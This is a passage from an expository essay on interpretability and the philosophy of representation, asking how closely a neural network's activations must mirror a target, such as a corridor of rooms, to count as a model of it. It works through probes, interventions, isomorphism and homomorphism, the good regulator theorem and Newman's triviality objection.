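# How closely a neural network's internal state must mirror its target to count as a model of it

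## What it means for one structure to mirror another

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes down the steps, people have to look inside the finished network to find out what procedure it follows. Researchers who do this, in the field of interpretability, often report that a network "has a model of" something, such as the board of the game whose moves it predicts, the streets of a city, or the months of the year. The idea is old in psychology. Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events, and neuroscientists later found place cells in the rat brain, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in one spot.

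A claim that a network has a model of something is a claim about how the network works, so accurate output alone does not establish it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a program that correctly predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. It seems unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Their main example is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns camera images into motor commands, and that may compute in between a few numbers representing its position on a floor plan. If the motor commands depend on those numbers, an engineer can use them to explain a sudden left turn, predict what the robot will do in a spot where nobody has tried it, and send it elsewhere by overwriting them. If the commands depend on something else, the numbers may still represent the robot's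 position, but the engineer can't use them to explain, predict or change what it does.

### Activations, probes and interventions

For a given input, every unit in a network produces a number, its activation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the usual way to picture a layer of n units, as a space with n axes called the activation space. The layer's activations at one moment are a single point in that space. Some points can lie closer together than others, and one region can sit inside another, so the space has relations that might match relations in another structure.

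Philosophers call the internal item that does the representing the vehicle, and the thing it stands for the target. The most familiar sort of vehicle is a point in activation space. For language models, Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* also counts directions in that space, which may span many units, and the distances between activations that attention heads compute when they compare the words of a text with one another. It also distinguishes what the connection strengths store from what the passing activations carry. The claim that a network mirrors a city can therefore be tested only once someone specifies which vehicles are supposed to mirror which features of the city.

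In a toy example, four rooms, A, B, C and D, lie one metre apart along a corridor, and a small network steers a cart between them. One unit in the network has activation 0 when the cart is in A, 1 in B, 2 in C and 6 in D. These four activations are the vehicles, and the corridor is the target.

A probe is a simple function that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Most probes are linear, which for the corridor means a straight line from activation to position. The line that fits best (by least squares) is

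position = 0.470 + 0.458 × activation

and it puts the rooms at 0.47, 0.93, 1.39 and 3.22 metres, where the true positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3. It accounts for 87% of the variance in position. All the same, anyone who rounds its answers to the nearest room will mistake C for B. A probe in the form of a table with four entries would make no mistakes at all, which is one reason researchers restrict the functions a probe may use.

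Li and colleagues build their definition of a world model around the probe. The world produces the network's input through some process of observation, α. The first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into activations, and the probe, g, turns the activations into a simplified state. The researcher also has a separate rule, φ, that simplifies the world directly, as a floor plan simplifies a living room. The activations contain a model when the two routes agree,

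φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world, at least to a good approximation, and when φ and g are both simple. Many different living rooms can share one floor plan, so the definition allows for lost detail from the start.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network's output may depend entirely on other units. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they deliberately change an activation and watch what happens to the output. In the classic case, as Li and colleagues recount it, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. When they held that unit at zero, the network wrote continuations that human readers judged negative, and when they held it at one, the continuations were judged positive. The unit does not determine the next character,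 so it explains only one aspect of the output. A later paper by Donnelly and Roegiest questioned the unit's role in prediction, with results that Li and colleagues call unclear. In the corridor, the equivalent would be to wait until the cart is in A, overwrite the 0 with a 2, and see whether the network issues the commands it normally issues in C.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) combines probing and intervention in a three-condition test adapted from Harding. Activations represent a property if a probe can recover it from them, if performance drops when an intervention removes the information, and if copying in activations from another input makes the network process an input that lacks the property as if it had it. The third condition is included because a representation must be capable of being wrong.

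Whether an internal state mirrors its target is a different question from whether a researcher's explanation matches the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second kind of match explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has it when its intermediate steps agree with the network's activations, layer by layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation produce the same outputs as the network.

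### The definitions, and what they say about the corridor

The general notion is structural correspondence, which Williams describes as a way of assigning vehicles to external things so that a pattern of relations among the vehicles preserves a pattern of relations among the things. The two patterns can involve different kinds of relation. For example, place cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite one another strongly, so joint activity among the cells corresponds to nearness on the ground. In the corridor example, differences between numbers correspond to stretches of floor.

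To put this in symbols, let H be a relation among the parts of the target, for example "x comes before y along the corridor", and let V be a relation among the vehicles, for example "has a smaller activation than". Let f(x) be the vehicle for part x, so that f(D) = 6. The standard definitions are those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory*. A homomorphism from the target to the vehicles is a function f for which

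H(x, y) ⇒ V(f(x), f(y))

for all x and y. In words, wherever the relation holds in the target, its counterpart holds among the vehicles. Nothing stops f from sending several parts to one vehicle. Put a two-way arrow in place of the one-way arrow,

H(x, y) ⇔ V(f(x), f(y))

and count "is identical with" among the relations to preserve, and f becomes an embedding, which never sends two parts to the same vehicle. If in addition no vehicle is left over, f is an isomorphism.

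Whether two structures are isomorphic depends on which relations are counted. If order is the only one, the activations 0, 1, 2 and 6 are isomorphic to the corridor, because there are four activations and four rooms, and the activations match the order of the rooms in all six pairs. The two are not isomorphic if distance also counts.

| Pair of rooms | Metres apart | Difference between activations 0, 1, 2, 6 | Difference if C and D both have 2 |
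|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C and D | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B and D | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| A and D | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The activations preserve distance for three of the six pairs, and the other three all involve D. Whether the network's state "is isomorphic to the corridor" therefore depends on which relations the mapping must preserve, and someone who makes the claim may not have specified them.

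Leave D out and the remaining three rooms match their activations in both order and distance. That is the idea behind a partial isomorphism, an isomorphism that holds between some of the parts and relations and not all of them. Writers locate the partiality in different places. Mallory lets some items go unmapped, as D does here. Bueno, French and Ladyman (2002), in *On Representing the Relationship between the Mathematical and the Empirical*, whose subject is how mathematics applies to physics, keep every item and loosen the relations. They divide the pairs into three sets: R₁, where the relation holds, R₂, where it does not, and R₃, where it is undefined whether it holds. A partial isomorphism in their sense is a one-to-one pairing of all the items that satisfies

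R₁(x, y) ⇔ R₁′(f(x), f(y)) and R₂(x, y) ⇔ R₂′(f(x), f(y))

where the primes mark the relation in the second structure. When R₃ is empty on both sides, this is ordinary isomorphism. If nobody had yet compared D with the other rooms, either on the floor or in the network, the corridor would pass. As soon as someone finds that C and D are one metre apart and their activations four apart, it fails. The definition makes room for ignorance, and a known mismatch is something else. With a network, where anyone can read off every activation, known mismatches are the usual case, so the looser sense is the handier one.

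### One arrow or two

The literature on mental representation does not always use "homomorphism" in the standard way. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga first states the condition in words, for a map from vehicles to target: if V holds between two vehicles, then H holds between the things they map to. Artiga then gives a formula, offered as more precise, that uses "if and only if". Mallory's definition of a homomorphism is also two-way. Bueno and colleagues use a one-way condition to define a partial version of homomorphism.

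The difference does not matter for order along a line. If every earlier room has a smaller activation than every later one, a smaller activation can only belong to an earlier room, so the second arrow follows from the first. The difference does matter for other relations, such as "next door to" in the corridor and "differs by exactly 1" among the activations. Any two rooms whose activations differ by 1 are next door to each other, but C and D are also next door and their activations differ by 4. The activations therefore preserve adjacency according to Artiga's sentence but not according to Artiga's formula.

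An arrow from vehicles to target means that whatever one reads off the activations is true of the corridor, while an arrow from target to vehicles means that the activations include everything on the list. A network could do well on the first and badly on the second, and that might be good enough for some purposes. How strict the map must be to count as a model is a separate dispute.

The direction of the function f also matters. If f goes from vehicles to target, a many-to-one map means redundancy, since two activations might both stand for room A. Mallory, who once defined representation through partial isomorphism, now finds it strange to have ruled out such redundancy. If f goes from target to vehicles, a many-to-one map means that detail is lost. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, by Maley, uses this second direction and gives the example of a thermometer whose column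 moves only in whole centimetres between 0 and 100. The column has 101 possible heights for a continuous range of temperatures, so no isomorphism can exist. A small rise in temperature may not move the column, but the column rises only when the temperature has risen. The smallest difference in temperature that the column shows is the thermometer's resolution.

### Two rooms with one activation

Now suppose the unit has activation 2 in both C and D. The network has lost a part, because no probe, however complex, can recover from this unit which of the two rooms the cart is in. The relations are better preserved, since five of the six pairs keep their order and the sixth is a tie. The distance score is still three out of six, with the same three pairs correct.

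Whether the new map counts as a homomorphism depends on whether the relation is strict. If it is "strictly before", the condition fails, because C comes before D but 2 is not smaller than 2. If it is "before or in the same place", and the activations are compared by "smaller or equal", the condition holds for every pair. Maley writes the condition for the thermometer with the strict sign, though two nearby temperatures that share a height need the weak sign, which allows equality. But with the weak sign, a unit with activation 0 in all four rooms would also satisfy the condition trivially.

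The two-way condition fails here even with the weak sign, because D's activation is smaller than or equal to C's but D does not come before C. The condition still allows some merging. Suppose a fire door separates B from C and the relation is "on the same side of the door". Rooms C and D then stand in that relation to exactly the same rooms. With "both below 1.5 or both above it" as the matching relation among activations, the two-way condition holds. Two parts can share a vehicle without violating the condition as long as nothing on the list distinguishes them.

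### Rules that move the state

So far the corridor has stood still. The cart moves, though, and a network that tracks it needs some rule for changing its internal state. Gallistel's definition from 1990, which *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* quotes, maps "entities, relations, and operations" of the target onto those of the representing system, and operations are what the rules for change, the dynamics, amount to. The formal condition resembles the one for relations. If next(x) is the room after x, and n is the rule that updates the activation, the dynamics match when

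f(next(x)) = n(f(x))

so that moving the cart and then reading the activation gives the same result as reading the activation and then applying the rule.

If the rule is "add 1" and the activations are again 0, 1, 2 and 6, the rule gives 1 from A, which is right for B, and 2 from B, which is right for C. From C it gives 3, which is not the activation of any room. The nearest activation is C's own 2, so anyone who reads the result by the closest value will conclude that the cart has not moved. The third step is wrong even though the activations match the rooms one to one and in the right order. A different rule, which takes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 6, would get every step right with the same activations and the same three faulty distances. A match of relations therefore does not determine whether the dynamics match, and a probe trained on still positions cannot distinguish the two rules. Li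 and colleagues deliberately limit their definition to whether the network represents the current state of the world, and set aside what it would take to represent the results of actions.

The network with the merged rooms can track the cart's forward movement with the rule "add 1, but never go above 2", provided that a cart in D that tries to go further stays in D. The rule gives 1 from A and 2 from B, C and D, and every step is correct because C and D share the activation 2. This network therefore tracks forward movement better than the first one did with "add 1", even though it can't distinguish C from D. No rule lets it track backward movement, because the activation should drop from 2 to 1 when the cart moves from C to B but stay at 2 when it moves from D to C, and a rule that depends only on the activation can't give both results.

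## How complete the match has to be

The network with the merged rooms may be a better or worse model of the corridor than the one with four separate activations, depending on how much of the target a model has to preserve. Some writers say a model must preserve all of the target, and others deny that resemblance is what makes something a model.

### The case for a strict standard

Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. One of his examples was Kelvin's machine for predicting tides. Someone translates the state of the sea into gear positions, the gears turn, and someone translates their new positions back into a state of the sea. The forecast is right because the gears' movements parallel the tide's, so any relation that matters to the tide but has no counterpart in the machine could cause an error. Craik stopped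 short of requiring a complete match, though this reasoning favors one. He wrote "similar", and he valued such devices for being cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real process, which a complete copy would hardly be.

*Applications of an Implementation Story for Non-sentential Models* attributes to Craik the view that a model need only be isomorphic to its target. The paper rejects this view as too weak because it doesn't distinguish cognitive models from other representations. Other critics find isomorphism too strong. Both criticisms can be fair, because isomorphism requires a complete pairing between model and target but places no requirement on how the system uses that pairing.

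In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, Swoyer (1991) gives a reason to care about structure. When a representation and its target share a structure, we can draw conclusions about the target by reasoning directly about the representation. On this view, we can't use the representation to learn about any relation that the match leaves out. The activations 0, 1, 2 and 6, for example, give the correct order of the four rooms, but anyone who infers distances from them will put D much too far away.

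In the 1990s the philosopher Robert Cummins went further and held that to represent something is just to be isomorphic to it. This makes error hard to explain, because a bad map of a city would then not be a map of that city at all. Cummins responded by separating what a structure depicts from what the system applies it to. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, draws a similar distinction but uses homomorphism instead of isomorphism. The homomorphism fixes the content, and some causal or intentional mechanism fixes the target. The activations 0, 1, 2 and 6 would then accurately depict a corridor with a four-metre gap before the last room, and the network's error would be in applying them to this corridor.

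### What the good regulator theorem proves

If the strict view were a theorem, there would be little left to argue about. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, offered one. A regulator is anything that acts to control an outcome, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. The system produces an event s with some fixed probability, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measured by its entropy,

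H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and it is zero when one outcome is certain.

Suppose the cart's charger is in D, at the end of the corridor, and the cart is equally likely to start in any of the four rooms. From B, C and D the network always issues the command "drive to the end wall". From A it issues that command half the time and "advance one room" the other half. The cart then finishes in D on seven runs out of eight and in B on the eighth, and the entropy is 0.54 bits. This network cannot be optimal, because shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy. The core of the proof is therefore that all the responses an optimal regulator makes to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If several responses lead to that outcome, one can keep a single response and discard the rest without changing the entropy.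 This leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response to each event, a function h from S to R.

According to the abstract of the 1970 paper, the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". The theorem establishes only the mapping h, which may send many events to one response and so need not be an isomorphism. Conant and Ashby write of a "homo- or isomorphism" in their comments on the case where regulator and system receive the same input. Even "homomorphism" is too strong if the word means what it meant for the corridor, because the proof mentions no relations among the system's events that h would have to preserve. The only relation h is certain to preserve is identity, which every function preserves.

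The command "drive to the end wall" brings the cart to the charger from every room. A network that always issues this command is optimal and as simple as possible, and its h maps A, B, C and D to the same response. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers this kind of constant regulator and concludes that it makes no sense to interpret it as a model. The post also repeats Daniel Scholten's example of how odd the measure of success is, in which a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F scores almost perfectly.

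The word "every" in the title is also inaccurate. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and described those as unnecessarily complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take this as evidence that the paper fails to show what its title claims, and they point to the many simulated creatures in artificial-life research that do their tasks with no apparent model. Their own theorem, which does not require simplicity, is that whenever a system can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of good states, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the surroundings that are updated by sensory input. These beliefs may be trivial. The cart that always drives to the wall, for example, could have a single unchanging belief that it is somewhere in the corridor. The beliefs also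 depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the system, although Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the 1970 paper as a point of reference for their own definition, but they don't think its theorem is of immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. They do not go through the premises one by one, but the likely problems are that a trained network is seldom optimal, that nobody has shown it to be the simplest network that does the job, and that it usually receives only a partial view of the system, whereas the theorem lets the response depend on the exact event. Another problem would remain even with better premises. The theorem is about the regulator's responses, so a lookup table from rooms to commands satisfies it perfectly, but the claim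 that a network contains a model is about what happens on the way to the response.

### What newer theorems add

Several recent results assume only that an agent is nearly as good as possible on many tasks, rather than optimal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Richens and Everitt with a proof that an agent that does well under many interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and Richens and colleagues with a similar result for agents that pursue many multi-step goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the second result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole environment.

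Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, needs only good performance on average, and the argument shows where the pressure to model comes from. Take a state, an action and a possible next state. The agent first bets on whether n tries of the action will lead to that next state at most k times or more than k times, and then makes the tries. An agent that bets well for every k must in effect have a good idea of the probability, and anyone can calculate an estimate of it from the bets. The average error of the estimates is at most

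t/√n + δ/c

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Here δ is the agent's average shortfall from the best possible score, and t and c are constants that depend on which bets count as clear-cut. If those are the bets that the better side wins at least three times in four, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. With a shortfall of 0.02, the two terms come to 0.20 for a hundred tries and 0.05 for ten thousand. For a single try the bound is above 1, which no error in a probability can exceed anyway. Nayebi connects this with the weakness of the 1970 theorem, since a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control and fail once the goals take many steps.

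These theorems don't fully support the strict view. They show that an agent must make the distinctions its tasks test, and Nayebi says explicitly that no such theorem can show that it must make any others. They also recover the model from the agent's choices, so they don't show which activations, if any, a probe would find it in.

### Lost detail and spare copies

Maley objects that isomorphism leaves no room for differences in resolution. A defender could reply that the thermometer with 101 heights is isomorphic to 101 bands of temperature, but Maley thinks this gets the target wrong. Two stopwatches, one that ticks in seconds and one that ticks in tenths, measure the same time at different resolutions, whereas the defender would have to give each its own version of time. Whether time or temperature really moves in steps is a question for physicists, and nobody should have to settle it by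 looking at the instrument. Maley grants that a partial isomorphism could also handle some of these cases but finds a homomorphism simpler. Homomorphism also includes isomorphism as a special case.

Mallory conceded the point about which kind of map is needed, but for a different reason: isomorphism rules out redundancy. Maley also argues that structural representation is the same thing as analogue representation, in which a quantity such as the height of a column rises and falls with what it represents. Mallory does not accept this, and thinks structural representation also requires computations that act on the relations between vehicles. On this view, a recurrent network compresses a text into one running vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words, so it makes no use of the relations between those vectors, however well they match the target.

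Together, the two arguments make a good case against requiring isomorphism, but neither allows for errors. Maley's map has to be monotonic, so the thermometer's column may never drop when the temperature rises. A thermometer whose column dropped by one centimetre between 40 and 41 degrees would fail as completely as one whose column moved at random. A trained network is likely to have a few such reversals. Li and colleagues allow for them by requiring only a good approximation, and they add that what counts as good depends on context.

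### Success against similarity

If the match may be approximate, it comes in degrees. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, treat the degree of similarity as one variable and the system's success at some task as another. Their main thesis is that in a genuine structural representation the similarity helps to cause the success, which an experimenter could in principle check by distorting the match. They add that more similarity brings more success only within a certain range, beyond which further similarity either makes no difference or reduces success.

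They give two reasons. The first is that a representation that copies more of the target is more complex, so it uses more of a system's limited time and computing resources. A made-up formula illustrates the argument. Suppose similarity s runs from 0 to 1 and its benefit is 2s − s², so that each extra bit of detail helps less than the one before. Suppose also that the penalty for the resources used is c × s². Success is the benefit minus the penalty.

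| Similarity | Success if detail is cheap (c = 0.25) | Success if detail is expensive (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |

When representing detail takes few resources, success peaks at a similarity of 0.8, and a complete copy does only slightly worse. When it takes many, success peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero for a complete copy. The best degree of similarity is 1/(1 + c), where c reflects the resources that detail requires, so it depends on the system's resources and not on the target alone. An incomplete match may therefore be a sign of good design rather than a defect.

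The other reason is overfitting, which happens when a statistical model fits the accidents of its sample and then predicts new cases badly. This seems to me the weaker reason to limit similarity, because an overfitted model resembles the sample too closely and the target's lasting regularities not closely enough. For example, a cart that has learned exactly where the chairs stood on Tuesday still has a poor model of the room. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) reviews experiments on "double descent", in which networks first make fewer errors on new data as they grow, then more when they are just large enough to fit every training example, and then fewer again. A network can thus fit its sample perfectly and still generalise well, which complicates the argument from overfitting but does not affect the first reason.

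### Representation without resemblance

Some philosophers of science think it is a mistake to look for the right degree of similarity at all. Mauricio Suárez's *Scientific representation* argues that scientists often represent things by means of similarity, but not always, and that representation does not consist in similarity. Theories that reduce representation to resemblance treat the scientist's purposes as inessential, and Suárez thinks they are essential. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, distinguishes theories that emphasise objective relations, such as similarity and isomorphism, from those that emphasise what people do with a representation, and describes the conflict between them as only apparent.

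Emily Sullivan applied this line of thought to neural networks in 2023. Sceptics had argued that the internal structure of a deep network is too hard to interpret for anyone to reason from its parts to parts of the world. Kieval recounts Sullivan's reply in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*: the sceptics' idea of representation was too rigid. Highly idealised toy models represent their targets despite bearing little resemblance to them, because scientists interpret the models in ways that let them draw valid inferences. Sullivan holds that neural networks represent in the same way.

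Kieval agrees about idealisation but thinks that the comparison fails. People who use a toy model divide it into parts, decide what each part stands for, and reason from one part to another, whereas people who use a typical deep network only read off its prediction. Kieval worries that the notion of representation becomes trivial if reading off a prediction is enough for it, and that a large class of successful scientific tools represents nothing if it isn't. Kieval proposes that scientists can justify drawing inferences about a target by building knowledge of it into the network's design. For example, the design of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, pushes its estimates of the distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, as real distances do.

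Much of this dispute concerns whether a network represents something *for scientists*. Kieval points out that the user of a network's learned representations is the network itself, and that probes and interventions serve mainly to explain the network. For an internal model, the relevant inferences are the steps by which later layers get from the activations to an output. The inference-based view can be applied to those steps, but only by drawing on the view it was meant to replace. The lookup table for tic-tac-toe licenses only correct conclusions about the next board, yet it is the standard example of a system without a model. It differs from a system with a model in how the conclusions are produced, and Swoyer's shared structure helps explain that difference. Sullivan's point remains useful as a warning that the amount of resemblance alone can't settle whether a network has a model.

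### Four meanings of "significant"

Most claims about networks involve a partial but "significant" match, and "significant" can mean at least four things.

A match can be complete enough if it is better than chance. Li and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's internal states allowed predictions that were far from perfect but much better than guessing. They find it reasonable to count this as evidence that the network does more than memorise superficial statistics, though the network may still combine its model with various rules of thumb.

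It can mean **enough to explain success** at a task, which is the sense that matters to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski.

It can mean **enough to predict and steer some outputs**. Li and colleagues call a model causally complete if it determines the network's entire output. They doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT, but think it possible for networks trained on small artificial tasks such as modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Their weaker condition concerns one aspect of the output. If z is the state of the activations, f₂ the rest of the network, g the probe and q a function that picks out the aspect, the condition is

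q(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

for some function φ₂. In words, the simplified state that the probe reads is enough to predict that aspect. The aspect must also vary, or the condition would hold for free.

Finally, it can mean **rich**, in that the match covers many of the target's parts and relations.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. A network steers a cart through a square grid of sixteen rooms to a charger, which the cart reaches on 96% of runs. Each run passes through either room P in the east half of the grid or room Q in the west half, with equal frequency. These two rooms look alike to the camera, but the cart must turn left out of P and right out of Q. A researcher finds three candidates for an internal model in the network.

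Two "grid units" give the cart's row and column. A probe identifies the right room 90% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. The activations preserve nearly all the distances, but overwriting them has no effect.

A "lamp unit" is usually more active when the cart is in the east half, and a probe can tell from the unit's activity which half the cart is in 80% of the time. Overwriting that activity makes the cart flash the wrong lamp, but the cart still reaches the charger on 96% of runs.

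A "fork unit" is always on in P, always off in Q, and varies at random in the other fourteen rooms. Over the whole grid, it distinguishes east from west correctly 56% of the time. With a hundred readings spread over the rooms, that is too close to 50% to rule out luck. Yet when the researcher holds the unit on, every cart that comes through Q turns the wrong way, and arrivals fall to 48%.

| | Better than chance, over 100 readings | Explains success | Steers some output | Rich |
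|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid units | yes | no | no | yes |
| Lamp unit | yes | no | yes | no |
| Fork unit | no | yes | yes | no |

No two columns have the same entries, though some are related. A state that explains success must steer some output, since success depends on the outputs, but a state can steer an output without explaining success. Similarly, a rich match will normally beat chance, but a match can beat chance without being rich.

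### Whether any of them gives a threshold

Richness, or how much of the target's structure the internal state preserves, is the criterion least likely to give a clear cutoff. Conant and Ashby considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, a Mercator map and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no natural boundary between model and non-model. Counting the preserved relations doesn't help much, because the count depends on how finely someone divides them.

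Chance looks like a natural boundary, but whether a match counts as significantly better than chance depends on how much data the researcher collects. The fork unit fails with a hundred readings. With a thousand it would pass easily, although nothing about the network has changed. Freeborn borrows a more principled test from Daniel Dennett, for whom a pattern is real if a description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and supports predictions better than chance. In symbols, a hypothesis H captures something in data D when

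L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is length in bits, and L(D | H) is what it takes to record the data once H is known. This has a true break-even point, but the amount of data moves it too. A rule that guesses east or west from the fork unit saves about 0.011 bits per reading, so if the rule takes 20 bits to write down, it pays for itself only after some 1,800 readings. Freeborn also regards compression as necessary and not sufficient, since a network can compress its data by latching onto a superficial cue.

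Steering has a clear lower limit, which is having some predictable effect on the output rather than none, and a clear upper limit, which is causal completeness. The lower limit is not arbitrary, but it is very low, and the lamp unit meets it.

Success at a task comes closest to what people seem to want from the word "model". A task determines which distinctions the system needs. At the fork it needs exactly one, and a state that lacks that distinction is not enough for the task, whatever else it preserves. This fits Nayebi's result that competence requires the distinctions the tasks test and no others. Once the task is fixed, the researcher no longer chooses which relations count, though how much of the success a state must account for is still a matter of degree. For a network with a single purpose, training more or less fixes the task. A general language model has no single task, and Li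 and colleagues speculate that the most anyone can find in such a system is a "local" world model that operates in some contexts and not in others. Two researchers who judge the same internal state against different tasks may therefore reach opposite verdicts and both be right.

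## Ruling out matches that come for free

The task determines which relations an internal state has to preserve. The state may still preserve them by accident, or only because the researcher was free to choose what counts as preserving them. Williams warns that structural correspondences are everywhere, so if representation required nothing more, every structure would be a representation. The mathematician Max Newman proved a version of this in 1928.

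### Any structure in any set

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied to Bertrand Russell, who held that structure is all we can know about the world beyond our experience. For Newman, two systems have the same structure if they are isomorphic. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of acquaintances with lines, the drawing has the same structure as the group.

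Now let B be a set of n parts with some relation S among them, and let A be any other set of n items whatever. Pair the members of B with the members of A in any order, and write f(x) for the partner of x. Then define a relation R on A by the rule

R(f(x), f(y)) ⇔ S(x, y)

This is the condition for an isomorphism, and it holds because R was defined to satisfy it. Defining R this way requires knowing only how many members A has.

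Suppose the cart's network has a unit unrelated to position, with activations of 0.31 in room A, 0.07 in B, 0.92 in C and 0.55 in D. We can define a relation R that holds, in both directions, between 0.31 and 0.07, 0.07 and 0.92, and 0.92 and 0.55, and between no other pair. Under R, the unit mirrors "next door to" perfectly. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, as it did for Russell, then four items have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 two-place relations among them. These include every structure that a single such relation can give to four things, so the match shows only that the unit has four different activations.

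Newman concluded that a statement about structure is important only if it concerns a definite relation, given in advance. "Has a smaller activation than" is such a relation, unlike the list of pairs above. Most readers take Russell's letter in reply as a concession, but Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" was left out of the printed text.

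A definite relation isn't enough either. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that things can resemble each other however closely without representing each other. Cars from one assembly line are nearly identical, but none of them is a picture of the next. Hardly anything represents itself, even though everything resembles itself perfectly. Resemblance also runs both ways, but a duke does not represent the portrait that represents him. Similarly, two copies of one trained network match unit for unit, in relations that nobody had to invent, yet neither is a model of the other.

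### Isaac's two levels

Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, thinks the triviality objection confuses a mathematical level with a conceptual one. On the mathematical level, isomorphism is an exact relation between mathematical structures, and Newman's derivation is correct. On the conceptual level, the claim that a map represents northern California because the two are isomorphic is looser. It means that the map and the region both have parts and relations we can identify beforehand, that the relations mirror each other, and that there is some reason to expect them to. The reason is often a mechanism, such as the straight paths of light that carry a scene into a camera.

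Isaac's best example is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in the late 1950s. They knew that nerves carry a pattern from a cat's eye to its visual cortex, but not which features of the scene the cortical cells responded to. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then a slide went too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had to discover that feature, whereas Newman defined R. Hilary Putnam also relied on definition in 1988, when he argued that any physical system runs any simple program if someone labels its successive states to fit.

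This reply describes good practice well, but it is a weaker refutation than Isaac suggests, because Newman himself concluded that the relations must be picked out beforehand. For neural networks, the reply also leaves two gaps. First, it does not limit how many candidates a researcher may accept beforehand, and "some weighted sum of these four thousand activations" covers an enormous number of them. Second, the demand for a mechanism is too easy to meet, because every network, even one with random connection strengths, is a mechanism that carries structure from its input to its activations. A match can therefore have a real cause without being evidence of what the network has learned.

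### A definition that limits both maps

The definition of a world model that Li and colleagues propose, by which two routes from the world to a simplified state must agree, fills these gaps one at a time. In their diagram the network runs along the top, from the input X through f₁ to the internal state Z, and from there through f₂ to the output Y. The world W sits below X and the model M below Z. The observation process α leads up from W to X, the probe g leads down from Z to M, and φ runs along the bottom from W straight to M. The condition is then

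φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where ∘ means that the function on its right is applied first.

The equation is worthless without further limits on both φ and g. For any g, we can define φ as "do α, then f₁, then g", and the equation holds for the same reason that Newman's did. If φ is something sensible, such as the cart's position, but g may be as complex as we like, then f₁ could pass the camera image along unchanged while g did all the visual processing. The match would show that the image contains enough information to determine the position and that f₁ did not destroy it, which is mostly a fact about the image. If only g has to be simple, g could read off a single unit, and φ could be whatever tangled property of the world happens to make that unit active.

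Li and colleagues therefore require both maps to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher has specified in advance, since a class chosen afterwards to include whatever fit would not restrict the maps. The class for g might contain only linear functions, only the readings of single units, or only small networks. The class for φ is harder to specify. When the world is mathematical, as in modular addition, ordinary notions of a simple function are enough. Otherwise Li and colleagues use functions that a person can describe and understand, which they admit is a vague family. In practice, human labellers often stand in for φ.

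### Already in the input, or forced by the output

A network can satisfy all this and still deserve no credit, because the model was in the data before the network touched it. Li and colleagues call a world model **learned** only if there is no simple function h on the input for which

h = g ∘ f₁

This condition means that no probe as simple as the one used on the activations can read the same model from the raw input. Two examples show how demanding this is.

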